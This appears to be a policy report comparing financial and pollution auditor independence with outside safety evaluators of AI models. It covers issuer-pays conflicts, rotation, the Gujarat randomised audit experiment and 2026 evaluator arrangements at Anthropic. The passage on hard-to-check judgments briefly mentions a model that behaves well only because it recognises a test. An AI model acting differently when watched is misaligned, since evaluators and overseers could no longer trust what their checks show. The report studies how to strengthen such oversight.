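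Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes those that break the rules. Before 2002 the profession had largely policed itself through committees and peer review.

Companies also pay for the PCAOB, but the funding method gives them little influence over it. The board sets a budget, which the SEC must approve, and funds it through a levy on companies roughly in proportion to their stock-market value. A company can't negotiate the amount or choose to pay a different regulator. The PCAOB can't profit from the fines it imposes, because the Act directs them to scholarships for accounting students.

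This levy addresses the issuer-pays conflict more thoroughly than any of the Act's provisions for auditors themselves. But a public body is exposed to pressure from politicians instead of clients. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its duties to the SEC, though the provision did not survive in the Senate.

Audit committees are probably a better safeguard for accounts than they would be for AI safety. Shareholders pay for the audit through the company and are among those harmed if the accounts are false, so the directors who represent them have a reason to want an honest auditor. Many of the people a dangerous AI model could harm own no shares in its developer. An audit committee at an AI company could stop a chief executive from dismissing an evaluator who reports unwelcome findings, but directors and executives may both benefit from a quick release.

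### The SEC's four questions and the limit on one client's fees

No list of banned services can cover every arrangement, so the SEC also applies a general test. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) asks whether a relationship or service

- gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest;
- puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work;
- results in the auditor acting as the client's management or employee; or
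- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, stressed that the answers may depend on the particular facts. For Andersen the second question is easy, since it audited deals that it had helped design. Its internal audit work also raises the third. (The SEC has a separate ban on auditors holding client assets.)

The SEC doesn't read the first question literally, and could hardly do so when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act itself requires the client to pay. Any auditor who hopes to keep a client has an interest in pleasing it, so on a literal reading every ordinary audit fee would seem to fail. American law treats the basic fee as unavoidable and regulates what a firm earns or does on top of it.

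The international ethics code goes further and limits how much an auditor may depend on one client. If a client of public importance keeps supplying more than 15 percent of a firm's fees, the firm must resign after giving its fifth-year opinion. *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024), from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, notes an exception if there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay. The code also forbids firms to reward a lead partner for selling other services to an audit client. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* adds that other services may not influence the price of the audit, so a firm may not underprice an audit to win consulting work.

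The 15 percent limit protects small firms from large clients. It would not have restricted Andersen's work for Enron, because Enron's $52 million in fees would exceed the limit only at a firm with revenue below about $347 million, and Andersen's revenue was much higher. The rule on partners' pay comes closer to addressing Andersen's problem.

Some of the American rules are under revision. In May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, suggested that the PCAOB could revise or rescind its own ethics rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The PCAOB adopted them as a temporary measure more than 20 years ago, and they now conflict with newer rules. A month later Hohl denied that the SEC was trying to weaken independence standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor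 Independence Rules* (2026), which also reports that his staff are updating their published answers to common questions. That update is the first of three planned steps, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*, and the later ones might change more than guidance.

Another proposal would reduce the amount of auditing. Larger listed companies must currently have an auditor attest to their internal controls, the safeguards against errors and fraud in their accounts. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from this requirement, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the PCAOB has also restricted the naming of audit clients when it settles enforcement cases. That will presumably make it harder for investors to find out whose audit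 went wrong.

### Does a bigger fee buy a softer opinion?

Much of this law rests on the assumption that compromised auditors act deliberately. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception and unconscious bias is far more common. Their paper reviews earlier psychological research and reports no new experiment. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it and look harder for faults in evidence that doesn't. Researchers have found the same bias in professionals.

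They describe how an honest auditor might end up in a fraud:

1. In the first year the client uses an accounting method at the edge of what the rules allow, and the auditor lets it pass.
2. In the second year the client goes slightly over the edge. Objecting would cast doubt on last year's decision, so the auditor looks away.
3. In the third year the method plainly breaks the rules. The auditor approves it to avoid admitting two earlier mistakes, and hopes that the client will fix the problem.
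4. By the fourth year the auditor and the client are both hiding what they did.

At each step, an auditor who objects is certain to suffer for it immediately, while one who goes along only risks disgrace later. Going along is also easier because auditors mostly approve figures that the client has prepared, and experiments suggest that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Moore and colleagues would have auditors make their own assessments instead. The same reasoning favours evaluators who run their own tests on an AI model over those who review the developer's results.

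If the theory is right, harsher penalties for fraud will achieve little, because the auditor doesn't think there is any fraud. Disclosure may not help much either. Moore and colleagues cite research in which advisers became more willing to give biased advice once recipients knew about their conflict of interest, and recipients struggled to discount the advice by the right amount.

Later experiments support the claim that the bias is sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party swayed both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. If they had only been telling their side what it wanted to hear, their private judgments should have been more accurate. An experiment is much simpler than an audit, though, and leaves out review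 by colleagues and the threat of a lawsuit.

Data from real audits are less clear. A common test uses going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not stay in business for the next year. Clients dread these warnings because they can frighten lenders and investors. If consulting fees compromise auditors, they should issue fewer warnings to struggling clients that pay them more for consulting.

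DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between going-concern opinions and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held when they allowed for fees and opinions affecting each other, and when they looked only at fees above the expected level. One explanation is that auditors fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than they value the extra fees.

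In Australia, however, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher consulting fees gave distressed clients fewer going-concern opinions. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that such opinions are too blunt a measure to detect a loss of independence. An auditor knows that a missing warning will look bad if the company fails soon afterwards, so it may be strict about that decision but lenient about dozens of smaller estimates that nobody will examine.

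A more basic limitation is that these studies compare large fees with small ones among companies that all chose and paid their own auditors. Even strong evidence that an extra $1 million makes no difference would not show how the same auditors would behave if someone else hired them. The studies are useful evidence about consulting bans, but provide little evidence about the issuer-pays arrangement itself.

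### How companies shop for an auditor

A client that can't sway its auditor may be able to replace it. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data to show that testing whether this works requires asking what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. Early studies had instead suggested that it rarely worked because companies that changed auditors continued to receive many unfavourable opinions.

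Suppose company A has a 60 percent chance of a warning from its present auditor and a 45 percent chance from a new one, so it switches. Company B has a 20 percent chance from its present auditor and a 35 percent chance from a new one, so it stays. These choices give the two companies an average chance of 32.5 percent, compared with 47.5 percent if each had done the opposite. But an observer sees companies that switch getting warnings 45 percent of the time and companies that stay getting them 20 percent of the time, and wrongly concludes that switching doesn't help companies avoid warnings.

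The probabilities are hard to estimate for choices that companies didn't make, so Lennox used a statistical model. He concluded that British companies did shop successfully for favorable opinions. In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002), he applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals. These dismissals also came significantly later in the reporting period than others, as one would expect if companies waited to see what opinion the auditor was likely to give.

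Most dismissals therefore had other motives, but about one in six is still a lot when the companies involved are those with something to hide. The practice continued after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, even though audit committees, not managers, were by then formally hiring the auditors. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies between 2004 and 2012, which found that they could still get auditors who were less likely to raise concerns.

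A company looking for a lenient auditor has a harder time than the banks that shopped for credit ratings. It gets one audit opinion a year and can't commission three and publish the best. A US-listed company must also announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Requiring AI companies to do the same when they drop an evaluator would impose very little burden.

### Changing the partner or changing the firm

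In company auditing, rotation comes in two forms, which have quite different effects.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to step aside after five years, but their firm can keep the client. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* extended rotation to other senior partners on the team, who must leave the audit after five or seven years, depending on their role. A new partner has fewer friendships at the client. But the partner's firm still wants next year's fee, and finding a serious error in past accounts would mean exposing the colleague who missed it.

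Firm rotation requires a company to change audit firms. Moore and colleagues proposed a change after a fixed term of perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss the auditor. Many rotation rules do not include this ban on dismissal.

A fixed term reduces how much money an auditor can lose by displeasing its client. Suppose an audit earns a firm $2 million in profit a year. If the firm expects to keep the client for another 20 years, dismissal would cost it $40 million, ignoring interest. Under a ten-year limit, it has at most $10 million at stake halfway through the term and nothing in the final year. The auditor should also be more careful if it knows another firm will go through the same accounts, since the successor has no reason to hide old mistakes.

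Rotation reduces auditors' familiarity with their clients and some of their fear of dismissal, and it can interrupt the slide into fraud that Moore and colleagues describe. But the client still pays the auditor and chooses the replacement. With a ten-year limit, about a tenth of all audits would need a new auditor each year, so firms would have to compete for clients more often. Moore and colleagues expect this to make auditors more careful of their reputations. It might, but some clients will look for an auditor with a reputation for being accommodating rather than strict.

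In 2002, Congress asked for a study of mandatory audit firm rotation instead of requiring it. The General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence. Nearly all the largest audit firms had told it that the first year of a new audit would cost at least 20 percent more, though these firms stood to lose long-standing clients and so had an incentive to give a high estimate. The PCAOB asked for public comment on rotation in 2011. Companies and audit firms objected strongly, the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the project soon afterwards.

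The European Union made rotation of audit firms mandatory in a 2014 regulation that took effect in 2016. Listed companies, banks and insurers must change audit firm after ten years, and the old firm can't return for four years. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids at the ten-year mark, or to 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. With these extensions, a firm can keep a client for most of a partner's career, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of preventing cosy relationships. The extra time is easier to justify for joint audits, because each firm can see what the other is prepared to accept. EU law also limits the tenure of those who audit large online platforms.

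### What rotation did in Italy, China and South Korea

Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, longer than almost any other country. For much of that time, companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine. This lets researchers separate the effects of familiarity from those of wanting to keep the job, because an auditor in its eighth year knows the client well but cannot be reappointed when its term ends.

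Mara Cameran and two colleagues used this feature in a 2016 study and found that auditors became more conservative in the last of the three terms, meaning that the accounts they approved were quicker to recognise bad news. The last term should have been the worst if familiarity were the main danger, so the result suggests that the hope of reappointment did more harm. This supports long fixed terms that the client can't renew.

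Another study by Cameran and colleagues, published in 2015, found that new audit firms worked more hours in the first year but charged less than normal, presumably to win the client, and then more than recovered the discount in later years. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation than later in the auditor's tenure. A new auditor doesn't know which subsidiary has always been late with its figures or which estimates deserve suspicion, so it has to rely more on what the client says. Under a nine-year limit, those first three years are a third of an auditor's full term.

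China requires audit partners to rotate, and its regulators collected data on the corrections that auditors required to companies' draft accounts. Researchers normally see only the published accounts. Using these data, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang reported in a 2014 paper that corrections were significantly more frequent in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner may have been more careful because a colleague would soon see the files, and the new partner brought a fresh perspective.

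Judging from these studies, partner rotation seems to give the benefits of a fresh look without losing what the audit firm knows, though companies may be able to exploit a choice of partners too. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing partners. It contrasts this with earlier research on China, where companies did shop among partners. Whether partner rotation helps may therefore depend on who picks the next partner.

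From 2006, South Korea required listed companies to change audit firm after six years. It dropped the rule a few years later and has since tried something stronger. In a 2014 paper on the six-year rule, Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett found that audit hours and fees rose, but they found no significant change in audit quality. They measured quality by how far reported profits departed from what a company's circumstances would predict. This measure is crude, and a few years may be too short to see an effect.

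Moore and colleagues also called the evidence on mandatory rotation mixed, even though they recommend it. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers can measure. Accounting researchers can observe fees, hours and unusual profits, but they seldom observe the large frauds that a familiar auditor would miss and that rotation is meant to prevent. Such frauds are rare, so even a rule that halved them could easily appear to have no effect in a sample of a few hundred companies.

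### South Korea's government-appointed auditors

An accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering led the South Korean government in 2017 to take the choice of auditor away from companies for part of the time. Under a law in force since November 2018, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must then accept one designated by the Securities and Futures Commission for three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Exemption from 'Auditor Appointment' for Companies with Excellent Governance*. The company still pays the designated auditor's fees.

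Designating a company's auditor for three years removes more of the company's power than ordinary rotation does. During those years the company can't shop for a favorable opinion, and the auditor doesn't need to please it to keep the job. The auditor the company chose for the preceding six years also knows that one the company didn't choose will take over on a fixed date. But a designated auditor still has some reason to go easy if it hopes to win later business from the company, or from other companies that will hear how it behaved.

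Evidence from an older Korean scheme is encouraging. Since the 1990s, regulators have designated auditors for certain companies that seemed likely to manipulate their profits. Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found in 2009 that these companies reported less profit that depended on management's discretion than companies that picked their own auditors. But the companies with designated auditors knew the regulator was suspicious of them, and that alone may have made them more cautious.

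There are no such results yet for the present scheme. When the government considered changing it in 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* listed insufficient research among the obstacles. The options included letting companies choose their own auditors for nine years before designation, and designating auditors for two years instead of three.

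Companies told the financial regulator that the quality of audits had barely improved, and that new auditors quarrelled with old ones and made unreasonable demands for documents. Foreign investment banks, domestic pension funds and credit-rating agencies took a favourable view, as Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies* reports. Both sides may be describing the same behaviour, since an auditor that asks for more documents and questions its predecessor's decisions annoys the company but reassures investors. Some of the friction surely also comes from knowledge lost when the auditor changes, though it is hard to say how much without better data.

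The government has since relaxed the scheme for some companies and extended it for others. According to Asia Business Daily, new rules were due to take effect on May 20, 2025, letting the commission postpone designation by three years for companies with excellent audit governance. Such a company can choose its own auditor for nine years instead of six. Asia Business Daily's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral* reports that three companies received a postponement that September. Concentrating designated auditors where governance is weakest makes sense, as long as officials can tell whether a company's governance works in practice. Impressive credentials are not enough to show that, since Enron's own audit committee included a former dean of Stanford's business school.

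A plan announced in early 2026 would extend auditor designation to more unlisted companies. Asia Business Daily's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection* notes that the regulator can already appoint an auditor for a listed company that has changed auditors at least twice in three years. This is a good response to opinion shopping because a company that changes auditors too often can lose the right to choose one.

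### Rotation among a handful of evaluators

Rotation requires enough competent auditors to take turns. If each auditor serves a client for T years and must then stay away for C years, the client needs at least 1 + C/T auditors, rounded up. The EU's basic rule is ten years on and four off, so two audit firms are enough. AI models change much faster than company accounts, so a regulator might prefer two-year terms. With the same four years off, each AI company would need three evaluators.

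Conflicts of interest reduce the number of eligible auditors. Suppose five groups can properly test a frontier model. If one of them helped design the company's safeguards and another employs people who own its shares, only three remain, the minimum needed for rotation. Company auditing has the same problem despite having far more money and people. Andersen's collapse left four large firms, and a multinational that buys consulting from two of them can choose its auditor only from the other two.

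Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay within the 15 percent limit, and simple arithmetic supports them. An auditor whose clients all pay the same fees needs at least seven to keep each within 15 percent of its income, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Even an auditor that worked for all six on equal fees, with no other income, would get almost 17 percent from each. To meet the limit, it would need substantial income from elsewhere, such as governments, philanthropy or companies that use AI. Raising the limit would weaken the protection it provides.

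When evaluators are scarce, a company has fewer chances to find a lenient one. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found that American companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, but mainly where audit firms competed hard for business. Rotation seems to call for encouraging many new evaluators to enter the market, but that could make shopping easier unless someone other than the company assigns the evaluators.

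Losing an evaluator's knowledge of the company may be especially harmful in AI. Italian auditors seem to have needed about three years to get to know a client, even though accounting rules are much the same everywhere. An AI evaluator has to learn a company's training methods, internal tools and monitoring systems, many of them secret, and the company may replace much of this within a year. With short terms and no handover, evaluators could spend most of their terms still learning about the company, when they depend most on its own explanations.

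Overlapping terms would reduce this problem. A company could have two evaluators at a time, each serving four years, with one replaced every two years. It would then always have one evaluator with at least two years' experience of its systems and another that was fairly new. If each evaluator had to stay away for four years after its term, the scheme would need four evaluators for every company. The company would also have to pay for two evaluations and share its secrets with more outsiders.

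A cheaper option is to keep the evaluator and rotate the person who leads the work, as American audit firms do. The Chinese results suggest that this can expose errors, at least around the time of the change. It works only if the evaluator has a second person who can lead the work and is willing to contradict the first, and a group of a dozen researchers may not have one.

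## The Gujarat experiment: changing who pays the auditor

The studies of company auditors did not show how auditors would behave if someone other than the client hired and paid them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this with pollution auditors. In 2009 and 2010, about half of the factories in the study kept choosing and paying their auditors, while researchers assigned and paid auditors for the rest. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the assigned auditors reported far more truthfully and that the factories they audited then polluted less.

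### An audit that nobody trusted

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal, and the High Court responded by requiring outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for the one in Gujarat. Each factory hired a certified audit firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

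The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, a much shorter limit than the EU sets for company auditors.

None of this made the audits reliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. Factory owners asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought they were inaccurate.

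### Too many readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of this limit, and only 7 percent exceeded it. When independent engineers measured the same factories, they found 19 percent of readings in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

A cluster just below a limit doesn't prove cheating. Factories might spend only as much on filters as they need to pass, or officials friendly to industry might set the limit at a level that most factories can just meet. In either case the engineers should have found the same cluster, but they didn't. They also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document an excellent result.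 If so, some auditors were inventing readings, not just adjusting them in the client's favour.

Across all air and water pollutants, about 56 percent of the engineers' readings met the legal limits, compared with about 85 percent of the auditors' readings. The 29-percentage-point difference is the rate of false compliance.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

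1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that they had raised for the study. The factory paid nothing, and the fee did not depend on the report.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. The auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not where.
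4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the back-check from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of back-checks for that pollutant. If an auditor reported 140, the engineers found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be (140 − 200)/100 = −0.6. They averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results.

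The bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with an independent measurement, whether the factory passed or failed, unlike a fee that a client pays only for a favourable report.

### More honest reports and cleaner water

Under the new system, the rate at which auditors falsely reported compliance fell from about 29 percent to about 5 percent. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system reduced this understatement by nearly 70 percent. Some false reporting continued. For particles in smoke, the assigned auditors still reported 39 percent of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

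About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, though that estimate was imprecise, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, describes a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, which obscures this difference. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

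The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of the regulator's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the factory's power, compared with under 10 percent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

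Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the new system's benefits at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300. Their cost estimate includes what factories spent on pollution-control equipment but not what they spent on running it.

### Why the result is causal, and what it leaves open

Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so the two groups should have been similar on average, and the researchers' checks found few differences. A general improvement in factories or a stricter regulator would have affected both groups.

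About 30 percent of factories filed no audit report in a typical year, which could have biased the comparison of reports if the dirtiest factories were more likely to skip filing in one group. But the groups filed at similar rates, and the fall in false compliance remained when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of factories that didn't file. Their final pollution survey also included factories that had filed no report.

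Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new system. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives mattered, and that the difference was not only due to more honest or skilled auditors joining the new system.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show what each would achieve by itself, including the change in who paid the auditor. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group to give clear answers.

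When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system relative to the old one. Auditors at factories under the old system also seemed to report more accurately after engineers had recently back-checked one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking the auditor's work matters a great deal. Rotation was not enough, since the old system already had a three-year limit.

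Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. With only a central pool, factories could still shop for a lenient auditor, and random assignment alone could leave the fee too low to cover the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. The argument is convincing, but the experiment did not test it.

A writer on the blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that almost any change would have improved it. This is a fair point about the auditors' reports, though it was less obvious that factories would then pollute less. It is also a reason to expect smaller gains where auditors already do careful work or fear lawsuits.

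### What Gujarat and India adopted

The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and J-PAL reports that factories pay a fixed price. Factories are therefore paying for their audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. The Franken amendment would have created a similar system for bond issuers.

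Gujarat did not adopt the independent back-checks. 3ie reports that, as of 2019, officials were reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects the reason was a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives results for this reduced version, so the original study's 80 percent fall in false reports of compliance is not a reliable guide to how well it works.

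The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but kept their existing rules. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment and forbid auditors from checking their own earlier work. The rules leave the amount and payment of audit fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. They give auditors the right to enter a site and collect samples for audits that government bodies assign, but do not mention this right for audits that companies assign.

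*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary published by Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. According to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*, the council will certify, register and monitor auditors. The council's president is the minister for commerce and industry. Taking the choice of auditor away from individual factories helps less if the body in charge is itself reluctant to burden industry.

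### Judgments that are hard to check

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because an engineer could return within days and repeat the measurement cheaply. Even then, pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little. Suppose honest readings differ from back-checks by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and an auditor understates every reading by 0.3. The average of four comparisons would have a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5 from chance alone, which would hide the bias. With 100 comparisons, this falls to 1/√100 = 0.1, and the bias becomes fairly clear.

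Some AI evaluations, like smokestack readings, can be checked by repeating the measurement. If an evaluator reports that a model answered 4 percent of a fixed set of dangerous requests, another evaluator can run the same requests on the same version of the model, provided the company allows it. But an evaluator may also have to judge whether the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, or whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. A second expert could disagree in good faith, and there may be no measurement to settle the question. Paying evaluators to agree with each other might just teach them to guess each other's answers.

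A custodian's decision about who may access a model's weights is even harder to check. A second custodian would see the same request and could believe the same lie. If the custodians refuse access, nobody learns what the person would have done with the weights, and if they grant it, any misuse may stay hidden.

One partial solution is to create cases where the right answer is known. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could give evaluators a model with a planted flaw, or send custodians a request they ought to refuse. This would catch carelessness, but it would be a weaker test of courage, because refusing a fake request from a stranger is much easier than refusing a real one from the chief executive of the company that pays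 the custodian.

Random assignment may still help when back-checks are impractical. Italian towns must have professional auditors review their accounts. Mayors could choose these auditors until a 2011 reform introduced a random draw, which each town adopted when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns that had switched increased their budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent compared with towns that had not, mainly by collecting more property tax.

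These auditors advise on budgets throughout a three-year term, and Vannutelli notes that their work is much harder to back-check than pollution reports. In that respect they are closer to AI evaluators than Gujarat's auditors are. But the study measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits, and better advice could partly explain the better finances.

The effects were larger in towns where mayors probably had the most influence over their auditors, but they also increased with the auditor's expertise. Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and having enough information. Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies would involve the same trade-off if the pool included evaluators with no experience of frontier models. Random assignment might also be hard to keep in place. In Italy, larger municipalities regained the power to appoint the heads of their audit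 committees in December 2019.

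## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Gujarat and Italy took the choice of auditor away from the party being audited. Frontier AI companies still choose their own evaluators, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. The agreements differ widely in who pays, what the evaluators can see and what they may publish.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he urged AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training methods, according to the pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access, according to The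 Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Turning these promises into contracts was harder. Both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The details of how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

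### Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic

On September 18, Anthropic announced its first embedded partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes evaluating Anthropic's models and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

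This is an issuer-pays arrangement, and Anthropic doesn't present it as ideal. The company cited the urgency of the work and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

The fee may matter less than Anthropic's other business with Accenture. Anthropic had earlier announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models, and a joint product to help companies use Claude to write software. The two companies were also developing products together for banks, hospitals and governments. If Faculty found a serious safety problem in Claude, some of those customers might delay their purchases, and another part of Accenture would lose money.

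Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. But Andersen sold its consulting to Enron, whereas Accenture helps Anthropic sell to others, so a ban on selling extra services to an audit client might not cover Accenture's work. The first of the SEC's four questions, whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a mutual interest, fits better because Accenture and Anthropic both gain when a bank buys Claude.

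Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this one. The same was true of Andersen, but that did not protect the partners whose careers depended on Enron. Accenture could reduce the problem by making sure that the pay and promotion of Faculty's evaluators don't depend on sales of Claude, and that nobody in sales can edit their reports.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As The Straits Times reports, the letter sets three minimum conditions:

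- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems to clearly fail the second condition. There is no sign that it fails the third, because a company can pay an evaluator directly without making payment depend on the result. The letter therefore permits ordinary fees, as the accountants' code does, and focuses on the circumstances around them.

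Anthropic later set a stricter test in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. They should also be financially and operationally independent of it, according to the summary in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Faculty's evaluators don't seem financially independent while Anthropic funds their work, unless the test applies to Accenture as a whole.

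### METR's terms at Anthropic

The other early partner, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), is a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. On October 15 Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. METR uses its own money for this work.

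Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Some of the architecture might be relevant to safety, but the exclusions are few, and METR can at least tell readers what it didn't see.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

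Few evaluators have terms this good. Anthropic is building three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
3. The third tier adds access like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in it.

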